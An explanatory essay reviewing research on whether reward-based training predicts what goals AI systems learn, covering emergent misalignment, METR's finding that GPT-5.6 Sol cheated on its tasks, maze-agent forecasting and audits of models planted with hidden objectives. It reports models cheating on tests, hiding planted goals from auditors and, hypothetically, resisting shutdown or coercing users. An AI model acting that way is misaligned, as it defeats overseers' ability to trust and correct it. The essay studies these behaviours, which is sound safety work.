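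Models also do not always tie a behaviour to the condition the prompt states. The models that Dubiński and colleagues had inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" sometimes took on the persona of Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learned to associate misbehaviour with an invented word, and often misbehaved even when told that the word did not apply. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts bring back the suppressed behaviour more effectively when they put the network in an internal state like the one it was in during training, and this similarity predicts their effect better than similarity between the texts does. The same problem arises in CoinRun. No training prompt forbade unexpected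 characters, so the data did not separate "when told to" from "when the subject comes up".

### Why should bad code lead to bad medical advice?

The toy model has only one behaviour, so it cannot explain how training on insecure code leads a model to praise Nazis. Nadaf describes two kinds of explanation for the link. In one, the model treats the training data as evidence about what sort of author it is supposed to be, and a careless or malicious author would misbehave on other subjects too. In the other, training changes whatever parts of the network help with the narrow task, and some of those parts also affect unrelated answers.

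Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make the best case that this is ordinary generalization. They collected 822 requests from real users that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the network's internal activity on each request and measured how far it was from the average activity on the harmful training data. Then they fine-tuned six models on up to four kinds of harmful data and scored how evil the answers were. The closer a request was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

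The link for any single request is probably weaker, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 requests and reported the correlation from whichever layer of each network gave the best one. For three of the four kinds of data, all but the insecure code, the closest requests also tended to be the most open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer.

They also changed the format of training data while keeping its content the same, for instance by putting bad medical advice into Python code. These changes cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. That is hard to explain if models simply inferred that they were playing a villain, because the advice was just as bad in either format.

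Their tests also count against the idea of a single internal "evil" setting. Earlier researchers had found that training on different kinds of bad data changed models in nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues found this only when the data had a similar format. In the model Olmo, bad medical advice and bad financial advice caused similar changes (similarity 0.77), while the changes caused by bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (−0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

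Nadaf's evidence suggests the opposite. Nadaf had a model read the same text twice, once after being told the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after being told the speaker was careful. Any difference in the network's activity therefore came from the description of the speaker. Much the same pattern of differences appeared in four unrelated subjects, including code, and it was there before any harmful fine-tuning. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to none. Blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the speaker pattern to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

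That would be close to decisive, except that the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be the only reason the behaviour didn't spread. Nadaf also tested only one modestly sized model.

Li and colleagues' distances indicate where a fine-tuned model will misbehave, but they don't explain why the misbehaviour takes the form it does. In the odd-tastes data, nothing in an answer about recorder solos is harmful, so a model that generalised only from the content might be expected to develop worse taste. Instead it became misaligned, and a prompt about being malicious and evil protected against this. In the Hitler experiment, the 90 relevant training answers matched facts of his life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11 per cent of the time when the question used the unusual answer format from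 those examples. This is hard to explain unless the model already had some idea of who fits those facts and what else such a person would say.

So the spread does seem to need the model's prior notion of what sort of character acts that way, at least in these cases. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this notion is patchier than a fully formed villain, and that the format of the data and its closeness to the question matter as much as its moral content. One can call all this inductive bias, an ordinary machine-learning term. But in the maze agents that Brown and Young trained, the bias came from the design of the network and a few million steps of earlier training. In a language model, most of it comes from an enormous quantity of human writing, and its content can't be inferred from the reward function.

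This matters for Pope's advice not to reward bad actions. Following that advice would have ruled out the insecure code, which is plainly bad, but not the recorder solos.

### Models that go after the score

The best recent evidence that rewards shape what a model pursues comes from systems in use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) takes the reward-side view that the policy is maximising the reward it gets, which isn't the reward its makers want. Adding a second model to watch for cheating only changes the reward function, and that model will have gaps of its own.

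In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended almost entirely on how the cheating was treated. R&D World gives the three estimates.

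| How METR counts the attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data on some of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so imprecise. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published, though they had no obvious reason to want a finding like this one.

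METR wasn't training Sol, so cheating on these tasks couldn't earn the model any reward. Whatever made it cheat came from its earlier training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents in a security incident that July seemed to have been driven mainly by learning how the program that scored them worked.

The simple RL story explains this case rather well. Developers reward models for passing automatic checks, and the models come to pursue passing those checks, even when nobody rewards them for it. One would expect this from Lukas Finnveden's objection to Turner, and it occurs in the setting that Turner hadn't yet analysed, RL that starts from a trained language model.

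The cheating doesn't prove that the models want reward for its own sake, since the kludges and schemers described in the behavioural selection model could cheat in the same way. The perfect-labels study adds another possible explanation, since training increased cheating even though the data contained no dishonest answers. Azarbal and colleagues think this is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today, and rewards that let some cheating through remain the more likely cause. But the result means that a developer who closed every gap in the checks and still saw a model trying to get round them couldn't conclude from that alone that they had missed one.

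## Can a learned goal be predicted before it is observed?

Pope and Yudkowsky both accept that reinforcement-learning concepts can describe a proxy goal after it has been observed. Forecasts distinguish their views better than descriptions do. If the standard concepts explain proxy goals in any strong sense, someone who knows how a system was trained should be able to predict what it will pursue before observing its behavior. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether anyone can make such predictions.

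### Bear fat with honey and salt

After Yudkowsky conceded that foragers could have poured honey over animal fat, he made the mixture part of his argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares imagine aliens who have studied human evolution. The aliens know that people evolved to crave energy and salt, so they predict that we will love raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but we buy ice cream instead. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the book's lesson that knowing how selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in other conditions.

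In November 2025 a blogger tried the aliens' recipe. He bought rendered bear fat and served it with honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers at a writers' residency. About ten people came, and six rated both the snack and ice cream out of ten. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both a ten. Both foods averaged 8.5.

The blogger warned against making much of this. The tasters had chosen to come and fill in the form. They may have enjoyed the novelty, and they were comparing a snack made with fancy salt and local honey with their memory of perhaps ordinary ice cream. Yudkowsky replied that the treat is not popular in supermarkets, and he suspected that some of his admirers were determined to prove him wrong. He asked why people weren't betting on its commercial success if a third of those who try it prefer it to ice cream. The blogger answered that bears are wild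 animals and that even a food truck would struggle to get enough autumn bear fat.

The exchange shows that the aliens need two forecasts, one about what people enjoy and one about what they produce in quantity, though six answers can't show which food people like more. Enjoyment depends on the inherited reward circuits. Production also depends on which animals people can herd and what sugar costs. Pope's method of looking at what earns reward helps predict enjoyment, but it doesn't supply the facts about farming.

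One commenter thought an outsider could have worked out most of those facts. People mass-produce what is easy to mass-produce, so an outsider could expect them to use domesticated plant-eaters and plant sugar rather than bears and honey. The commenter said digestion supports the same prediction, because a meal of pure rendered fat makes people feel sick, whereas cream, whose fat is already dispersed in water, is much easier to digest. Another reader, however, reported drinking 150 millilitres of olive oil over 45 minutes without trouble. People also have good reason to be disgusted by raw meat that might carry parasites.

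Others objected that this is much easier in hindsight. One asked for an equivalent forecast about a product of evolution that the commenter didn't already know about. The commenter replied that the explanation came from knowing about farming and from the experience of eating too much fat, not from reasoning forward from the ancestral environment. That is a sensible way to understand food, but it means the forecast used more than the training history.

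Someone else pointed out that the tasting could reverse the analogy. Yudkowsky worries about a system that seems to want the expected thing while its options are limited, then pursues something strange once it becomes powerful. If people liked bear fat best and ate ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, greater power would bring them closer to the aliens' prediction. The same person thought the worry still applied, since people who could design any food and alter their own taste buds would probably choose neither bear fat nor ice cream.

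### How precise does a forecast need to be?

The aliens correctly predicted the class of food, something rich in fat and sugar, but got the specific item wrong. Predicting the exact dessert may be impossible for reasons that have little to do with reward. Milkshakes, gelato and frozen yoghurt are popular too, and historical accidents may have helped determine which dessert became most popular.

A coarse forecast of a learned goal is enough for safety if the designer would judge every goal it allows the same way. Suppose the makers of the music app foresee only that it will learn to prefer either slow songs or quiet ones. They can't predict which song it will play on a morning run, but neither preference suits a runner, so they know to add data from mornings to the training set. The forecast "something sweet and fatty" is less useful to a nutritionist, because it covers both ice cream and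 a bowl of fruit and nuts, which a nutritionist would judge differently.

Yudkowsky is unsure what an AI will want but confident that we won't like it. These views are consistent if acceptable goals are only a tiny part of any class of goals we can foresee. In that case, a rough forecast is enough to expect trouble, but expecting success requires a very precise one. If acceptable goals are common, a forecast that the AI will want "roughly what we rewarded" is reassuring. So how precise a forecast safety requires depends on how closely an AI's goals have to match human purposes.

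How far ahead developers need to predict a learned goal also depends on how often they can check the system and whether they can stop in time. The commenter who thought ice cream was foreseeable compared the problem to driving up a mountain in fog. A driver doesn't need to see all the way to the summit, only farther than her stopping distance. People kept livestock for thousands of years before ice cream became common, which left plenty of time to notice where their tastes were leading. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that driving too fast to stop within the visible distance would be terrifying.

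### Forecasting the preferences of maze agents

Mazes are a cleaner test than food because researchers know each agent's whole training history. Brown and Young, who found that early goals can persist through later training, also tried to predict an agent's preferences from that history alone.

Each agent saw a picture of an 8-by-8 maze containing a goal object, which was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, which ended the run, and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. The run also ended if the agent hadn't reached the goal after 200 steps. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps and used one goal. The first analysis covered 108 agents, 12 trained for one stage and 96 for two. For the forecasting work, Brown and Young added 190 agents that had trained with distractors, objects that earned no points, bringing the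 total to 298.

They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. The 276 pairs came from 24 objects, including green ones and two shapes that had never been goals. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

Brown and Young set each agent's preference scores by watching that agent choose between some pairs, and the scores then predicted about 90 per cent of held-out choices. Because the scores came from the agents' observed choices, this wasn't a forecast from training. It shows only that the preferences are orderly enough to be worth forecasting.

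The agents' preferences weren't obvious from their training goals. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things.

### Latent policy gradients

The forecasting method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates RL on those. It starts by describing each object with a list φ (phi) that has ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 under "red", a 1 under "cross" and 0 everywhere else. The simulated agent gives the object a value

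v = φ · S w

Here w is the list of ten "latent" numbers that training changes. S is the saliency matrix, a table that sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how strongly learning about one feature affects another. The agent is more likely to choose an object with a higher value. If there is only one object, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v), where σ is the same S-shaped curve used for the music app's choice of song.

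Next, the method simulates training by changing w in small steps that increase the chance of reaching the goal. A constant τ (tau) controls how much randomness remains in the agent's choices, since real agents don't reach their goals every time. Without distractors, each step is proportional to

(1 − τv) × σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × Sᵀφ

The last factor is the direction of the step, which depends only on the goal's features and on S. The first factor shrinks to zero as the goal's value v approaches 1/τ, so learning stops there. Any second stage starts from the final w of the first stage.

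Once a stage has settled, the value of any other object φ′ has changed by

(1/τ − v) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

where v is the goal's value before the stage began. The change is therefore larger if the goal still had a lot of value to gain, and if S treats the other object as similar to the goal.

Brown and Young estimated that τ is about 0.70 for their agents, so each stage brings its goal's value to about 1.43. With the slight simplification that every feature starts at zero, their fitted matrix gives the following values.

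| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The red cross ends up at about 1.43 in both the first and last rows, but most of that comes from the shape in the first row and from the colour in the last. In the last row, the agent already valued red at 0.80 when the second stage began, so it could reach 1.43 without learning to value crosses much. The real agents also learned less about a new feature when the two goals shared the other feature. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. For example, a dog that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light. The method resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning,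 which predicts blocking for much the same reason.

The simulation can't run without S. Brown and Young found S by simulating many agents' training and adjusting S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the difference between the simulated and real choices. They fitted 57 numbers in total, which all 298 agents share.

### How good were the forecasts?

To test the method on unfamiliar training, Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained with one stage and used it to predict the choices of agents trained with two. They also fitted it to agents trained without distractors and predicted the choices of agents trained with them. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

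| Forecasting method | Held-out training histories | Two stages, fitted on one | Distractors, fitted without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, with no effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

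The method's error on two-stage agents was roughly half that of guessing, even though it had never been fitted to one. It also did much better than a forecast based only on the most recent goal. The order of the stages mattered less than the individual cases suggest, since ignoring it made the forecasts only slightly worse.

When fitted to all the data, the method correctly identified which object the agent preferred in 87.7 per cent of pairs, excluding near-ties. This fell to 79.0 per cent when Brown and Young considered only the choice between the two objects and ignored how often the agent reached neither. Both percentages come from agents whose data were used to set the 57 numbers. For unfamiliar kinds of training, the paper reports only the errors in the table.

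Mazes with coloured shapes are also unusually easy to describe. The experimenters knew which features to list, and they assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. They used one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages. They trained only one agent per history, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents whose training differed only in the random seed could prefer different coloured lines. A method that uses only the training history has to make the same prediction for all of them.

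Pope can fairly cite this study as a case where RL predicts, as well as describes, what an agent will pursue in new situations. The simulated agent learns by policy gradients, and the forecasts carry over to kinds of training not used in the fitting. But the update rule depends on S, which the reward doesn't determine. If every feature were equally salient and had no effect on the others, the rule would predict that an agent trained on a red cross values red and crosses equally, whereas the real agents clearly preferred crosses.

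Brown and Young could estimate S because they had about 82,000 test results from agents of the same design. Yudkowsky's aliens have never met a human, so they have no such results. The study is good evidence that learned goals can be predicted in principle, but much weaker evidence that anyone could predict the goals of the first system of a new kind.

### Forecasts about language models

Nobody has a short list of features for language models, so most forecasters have relied on judgement. Before Betley and colleagues published their finding that training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, they surveyed experts about what to expect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the survey showed the result was highly unexpected. The experts failed to foresee it, but this is a single result that was worth publishing partly because it was strange. Measuring how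 often experts are wrong would require asking them about many datasets.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They describe a side effect as a change in a model's behaviour outside the subject of its training data. For example, they report that a dataset about business skills, used to train Anthropic's released model Claude Opus 4.7, made the model more dishonest.

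Ye and colleagues searched automatically for datasets of about 150 examples that look ordinary but produce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. In one of their four methods, a language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets. The program generates data from each description, trains a small model on it, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. It keeps the most successful descriptions, edits them slightly, and repeats the process. The search also favours data that looks natural and whose effect is hard for language models to guess. Stronger models not used in the search then check the results. The searches produced 6,575 datasets that passed.

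Machine-learning researchers then tried to predict the side effects of 64 datasets, some more surprising than others. They were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86 per cent of the time, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

The researchers' score probably understates how well they would do on ordinary training data, since the search favoured datasets with hidden effects. But a test in which guessing gives 50 per cent is easier than a developer's real task of thinking of the side effect in the first place. Some of the effects may also have been small, because a dataset could pass if the behaviour clearly became more common and appeared in at least three test answers.

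The language model's 86 per cent is encouraging for screening data before training, but the data doesn't fully determine what a model learns. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly between save points. A forecaster who reads only the insecure code has to make the same prediction for every copy, so some predictions will be wrong. The model's starting state matters here much as S does in the mazes.

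*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for estimating unintended changes in a particular model without training it. On a task called Panda, the method predicted that a hidden behaviour would appear 23.2 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After training, the actual rate was 63.4 per cent. The method correctly predicted an increase but greatly underestimated its size. Checking the data for keywords or related meanings did worse, since both approaches predicted no change. On two other models, the method took between about a tenth and a quarter of the computing time that training took, which makes even a rough warning useful.

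Forecasts are better when the target is a score that developers are already trying to improve. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-3, changed a system's training data and predicted its score before each test. On a retrieval task, their average errors were 0.64 and 1.55 points, and their predictions generally improved as they saw more results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) uses 682 public training runs to test whether language models can predict the later part of a training curve from its beginning and the run's settings. Success on either task would show some understanding of training, but a system's score can rise as predicted while the system learns any of several goals.

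### Predicting how far a trait will spread

Developers can do better if they are willing to train a model and look at it once. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively, using questions about a single subject. They then measured how often the same trait appeared in answers about other subjects. The two rates followed a regular pattern:

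Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50 per cent into 0, about 84 per cent into 1 and about 98 per cent into 2. The constants α and β depend on the two subjects. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs about 31 per cent of the time. If its rate for medical advice rose to 84 per cent, its rate for home repairs would rise to 50 per cent.

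For 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted the results from all five models well. Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted the line to the results from four models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored these predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3 was a clear exception for one pair of subjects. After it was trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports, its line for medical advice had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

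Changes to the learning rate or the length of training that reduced the spread usually also reduced how much the model learned about the original subject. Training only the last three layers of the network usually made unsafe advice spread less for the same amount of learning, but it made little difference to how far flattery spread.

This forecast is useful to a developer who already knows which trait to look for. She can measure the trait in one subject and estimate how common it will be in another, if she has already tested similar models in both. But she can't use the line to find out which traits to measure. If she trained a model on business skills and never thought to check its honesty, she would have no rate to put into the formula.

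## What could a different methodology be, and what has it achieved?

The developer who never thought to check her model's honesty could look inside the network for signs of what it had learned, which neither the reward nor gradient descent tells her. Other researchers want a theory of which goals training tends to produce, a better reward function, or a mathematical account of agents that doesn't start from neural networks. Since Yudkowsky never specified his "different methodology", it is fair to judge each approach by what it can do about proxy goals.

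### Looking for a planted objective

Methods for finding hidden goals are hard to score on an ordinary model, because nobody knows the right answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a goal. They trained a language model to exploit the flaws of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model, and three of them found the goal. Those three could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

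This suggests that access matters, though four teams is a small sample. It is weaker evidence that goals can be read from a network's internals, because the successful teams could also search the training data. A human team can play only once per model, since afterwards it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a version that can run repeatedly. They planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, using four training recipes for each, and trained the resulting 56 models not to confess. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hard-coding answers to the tests for impossible programming problems while presenting the result as a complete solution. An automated investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

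| What the investigator had | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that had the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that wrote the openings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a copy of the model steered internally towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's text. Tools that read or changed the network's internals helped with some models but did worse overall. Steering the model towards honesty misled the investigator, because the steered models' outputs often described faults the models didn't have. The investigator also sometimes failed to use good evidence. For the model that hard-coded tests, a tool that labels active features inside the network returned labels about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles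 and code.

The results also depended heavily on the training recipe. When Sheshadri and colleagues used demonstrations to plant a behaviour and explicitly penalised the model for confessing to it, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. They warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that emerge more diffusely, and Pope and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about emergent goals.

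A newer approach is to train models to report what they have learned. *Spilling the Beans*, a 2025 paper, notes that models fine-tuned on insecure code can already state that the code they write is insecure. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model hundreds of known behaviours, then trained a single small add-on that made each copy describe its own. When they attached the add-on to new copies, those copies often described behaviours unlike any in the add-on's training. On the AuditBench models, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53 per cent, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for theirs, so the lead may be very small.

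Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a replica of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. With the add-on, the replica disclosed 16 of its 52 ways of exploiting reward models, compared with 2 without it. But it never disclosed the objective behind all of them, which was to get high scores from the reward model. An auditor would have a useful list of odd behaviors but would still have to guess the goal that connected them.

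*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to locate a planted objective and then remove it. The researchers separated a model's internal activity into a part it shares with other models and a remainder, and looked for the objective in the remainder. Suppressing the pattern they found there reduced expression of the objective from 100 per cent to zero, averaged over three objectives and two models, and left matched control answers unchanged. As in the experiments on the Sokoban agents, this shows that the pattern influences behaviour. But the method relied on matched sets of answers with and without the objective, which an auditor who didn't know the objective would have trouble assembling.

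Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, so in principle an auditor could ask one about the other model's goals. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that current oracles often give vague or made-up answers, and that four changes to their training improved their abilities only marginally. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles given extra training on the activity of models that were keeping a word secret could develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of becoming specialists. Since an oracle is itself a trained network, its makers also have to worry about what it has learned.

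### Why training may prefer the simpler goal

Even a reliable way to read a network's goal wouldn't explain why training produced it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that alignment needs such an explanation, one that connects patterns in the training data to structures inside the network, and those structures to behaviour in new situations. Most current alignment methods, including training on human feedback, work by changing the data a network learns from. Developers therefore influence its internal structure only indirectly, and without knowing much about how.

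The starting point is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It applies to systems such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. The possible settings form a landscape in which height represents error. A simple solution lies in a broad valley, because many of its parameters can change without raising the error much, while a complicated solution lies in a narrow one. If a learner assigns probability to each setting according to how well it fits the data, the broad valley can receive more of the total probability because it is larger, even when the narrow valley is slightly deeper.

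The theory makes this exact for large amounts of data. If we leave out some smaller terms, then

log-odds of simple over accurate ≈ (λₐ − λₛ) × log n − (Lₛ − Lₐ) × n

The subscripts s and a stand for the simple and the accurate solution, n is the number of training examples, and L is a solution's average error. The local learning coefficient, λ (lambda), measures a solution's complexity and is lower for broader valleys. The log n term favours the simple solution, but the n term, which favours the accurate one, eventually outweighs it because n grows faster than its logarithm.

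Suppose the music app's training data include a few mornings, so that "play quiet songs" has an average error 0.001 higher than "play songs she enjoys". Suppose also that the rule about enjoyment is more complex, with a λ that is higher by 10. The app would then favour quiet songs until it had about 117,000 examples. If the data contain only evenings, the two rules have equal error and differ only in complexity, so the odds in favour of the proxy, quiet songs, keep rising as more of the same data accumulate.

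Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer this as an argument for a research programme, and do not report an experiment in which anyone predicted or prevented a proxy goal this way. The mathematics describes an ideal Bayesian learner rather than gradient descent, though the two may behave alike. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 study of small networks trained on regression problems. Gradient descent first approached a simpler, general solution and later settled on a more complex one that memorised the training problems, which is the order the theory suggests. RL adds a difficulty because an agent's actions help determine the data it learns from.

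Latent policy gradients have a better record of forecasting goals so far than singular learning theory, but they rely on biases fitted to thousands of test results. Singular learning theory might one day let researchers derive such biases from the data. It would still be a theory of networks trained by gradient descent. The long-term aim is to choose training data that produce a desired internal structure.

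### A reward function for a brain-like agent

Steven Byrnes expects future AI to rely on RL much more than today's language models do, and he doesn't think anyone knows how to make such AI safe. The brain-like agent he imagines would predict the results of its plans, use a learned critic to judge whether a plan seems good, and correct the critic when the actual reward arrives. He wants to know what reward function a programmer could write so that a very capable agent of this kind would care about people.

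In 2025, Byrnes criticised "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known RL researchers. Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn mainly from their own experience to surpass human abilities, and Byrnes agrees. Silver and Sutton proposed building rewards from measurements of the world. An agent meant to improve a user's fitness might earn reward for a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, which the user's feedback would adjust.

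Byrnes replied that a sufficiently capable agent could earn more reward by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. If feedback counts towards the reward, the agent can gain by coercing people into giving good feedback. Adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination has a flaw of this kind.

One reader found the coercion example unrealistic because an agent early in training can't force anyone to approve of it and gets negative feedback if it tries. The reader expected the agent to learn a complicated proxy for reward that would fail only in situations far from its training. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning usually corrects such mistakes. If its critic overrates a plan, the agent tries the plan, gets less reward than expected, and the critic improves. He made two exceptions. Some actions are irreversible, such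 as rewriting the reward function or copying itself onto other computers. An agent may also deliberately avoid certain experiences, as people avoid addictive drugs, and so never get the reward that would update its critic.

These exceptions explain why Byrnes isn't reassured by RL's successes so far. When an agent misbehaves, developers change its reward or environment and run it again. He expects this to keep working until an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction and prevent it, perhaps by hiding its intentions.

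In his own research, he looks for clues in human social instincts. Some people are both very capable and kind, so he reasons that something in the human reward function must make kindness rewarding. He thinks these rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, as well as her actions and what happens to her. Many people would not enjoy being admired for something they hadn't done, even if the admiration were the same. An agent with rewards like these might have less to gain from faking good results.

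This programme has not yet produced a working design. Nobody knows how the brain computes such rewards, and Byrnes says that neither he nor anyone else has a good plan, though he guesses that a solution exists. One commenter doubted that any reward function would be enough, because a slightly smarter agent might always shift its attention from what it was supposed to value to whatever lies closer to the reward, such as the wire behind a button. Byrnes replied, much as Turner had argued about reward buttons, that the agent would judge any plan to touch the wire by its existing values. Nobody has tested this in agents that capable.

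Byrnes was also more hopeful about language models than later evidence supports. In 2025, he suggested that dishonesty in OpenAI's o3 was a minor training problem that companies would fix very soon without new ideas. A year later, METR found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that fixing cheating takes longer than he expected, even when developers know about it. This finding doesn't count against his work on brain-like agents.

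Byrnes describes the whole problem using the standard concepts of rewards, critics and plans, but he still considers it unsolved.

### A theory of agents

In the 2010s, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for an alternative mainly in the mathematics of idealised agents. They asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove, and how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues examined several ways of writing an agent's goals so that it would neither resist a shutdown button nor try to get someone to press it, but none met all their requirements.

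That result is useful because it shows the problem is hard even when designers can write down an agent's goal exactly. But it doesn't help with goals that gradient descent produces, which nobody writes down.

In 2018, MIRI announced that it was looking for new foundations for optimization that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent. This effort most closely matches the different methodology that Yudkowsky later imagined on Bankless. MIRI kept most of the work private, and at the end of 2020 it reported that it had largely failed.

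Others have continued the theoretical work. Vanessa Kosoy is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, with guarantees that hold even when the world is more complicated than an agent can model. John Wentworth studies whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, which might make it easier to find human concepts inside a network. Neither has yet produced a trained system that avoids a proxy goal ordinary training would have given it.

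In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI, with monitoring of the computer chips needed to build it. They no longer recommend waiting for a different methodology while AI development continues. This is consistent with their view that the field needs a method nobody has. But because they have no working alternative to compare with current methods, their case depends entirely on the claim that current methods will fail.

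### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Current methods do have results. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described an experiment from a research programme at Anthropic. For each of ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, flattery and reward hacking, they set five AI agents to work on a small open model that showed it. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected shortcuts, such as training on test questions or on answers from a stronger model. (An earlier agent, which Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, introduced that March, had reduced flattery, political bias and some ways of getting round a model's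 safeguards.)

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The combined score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores 0, while one that closes 50 per cent on all three scores 50 per cent.

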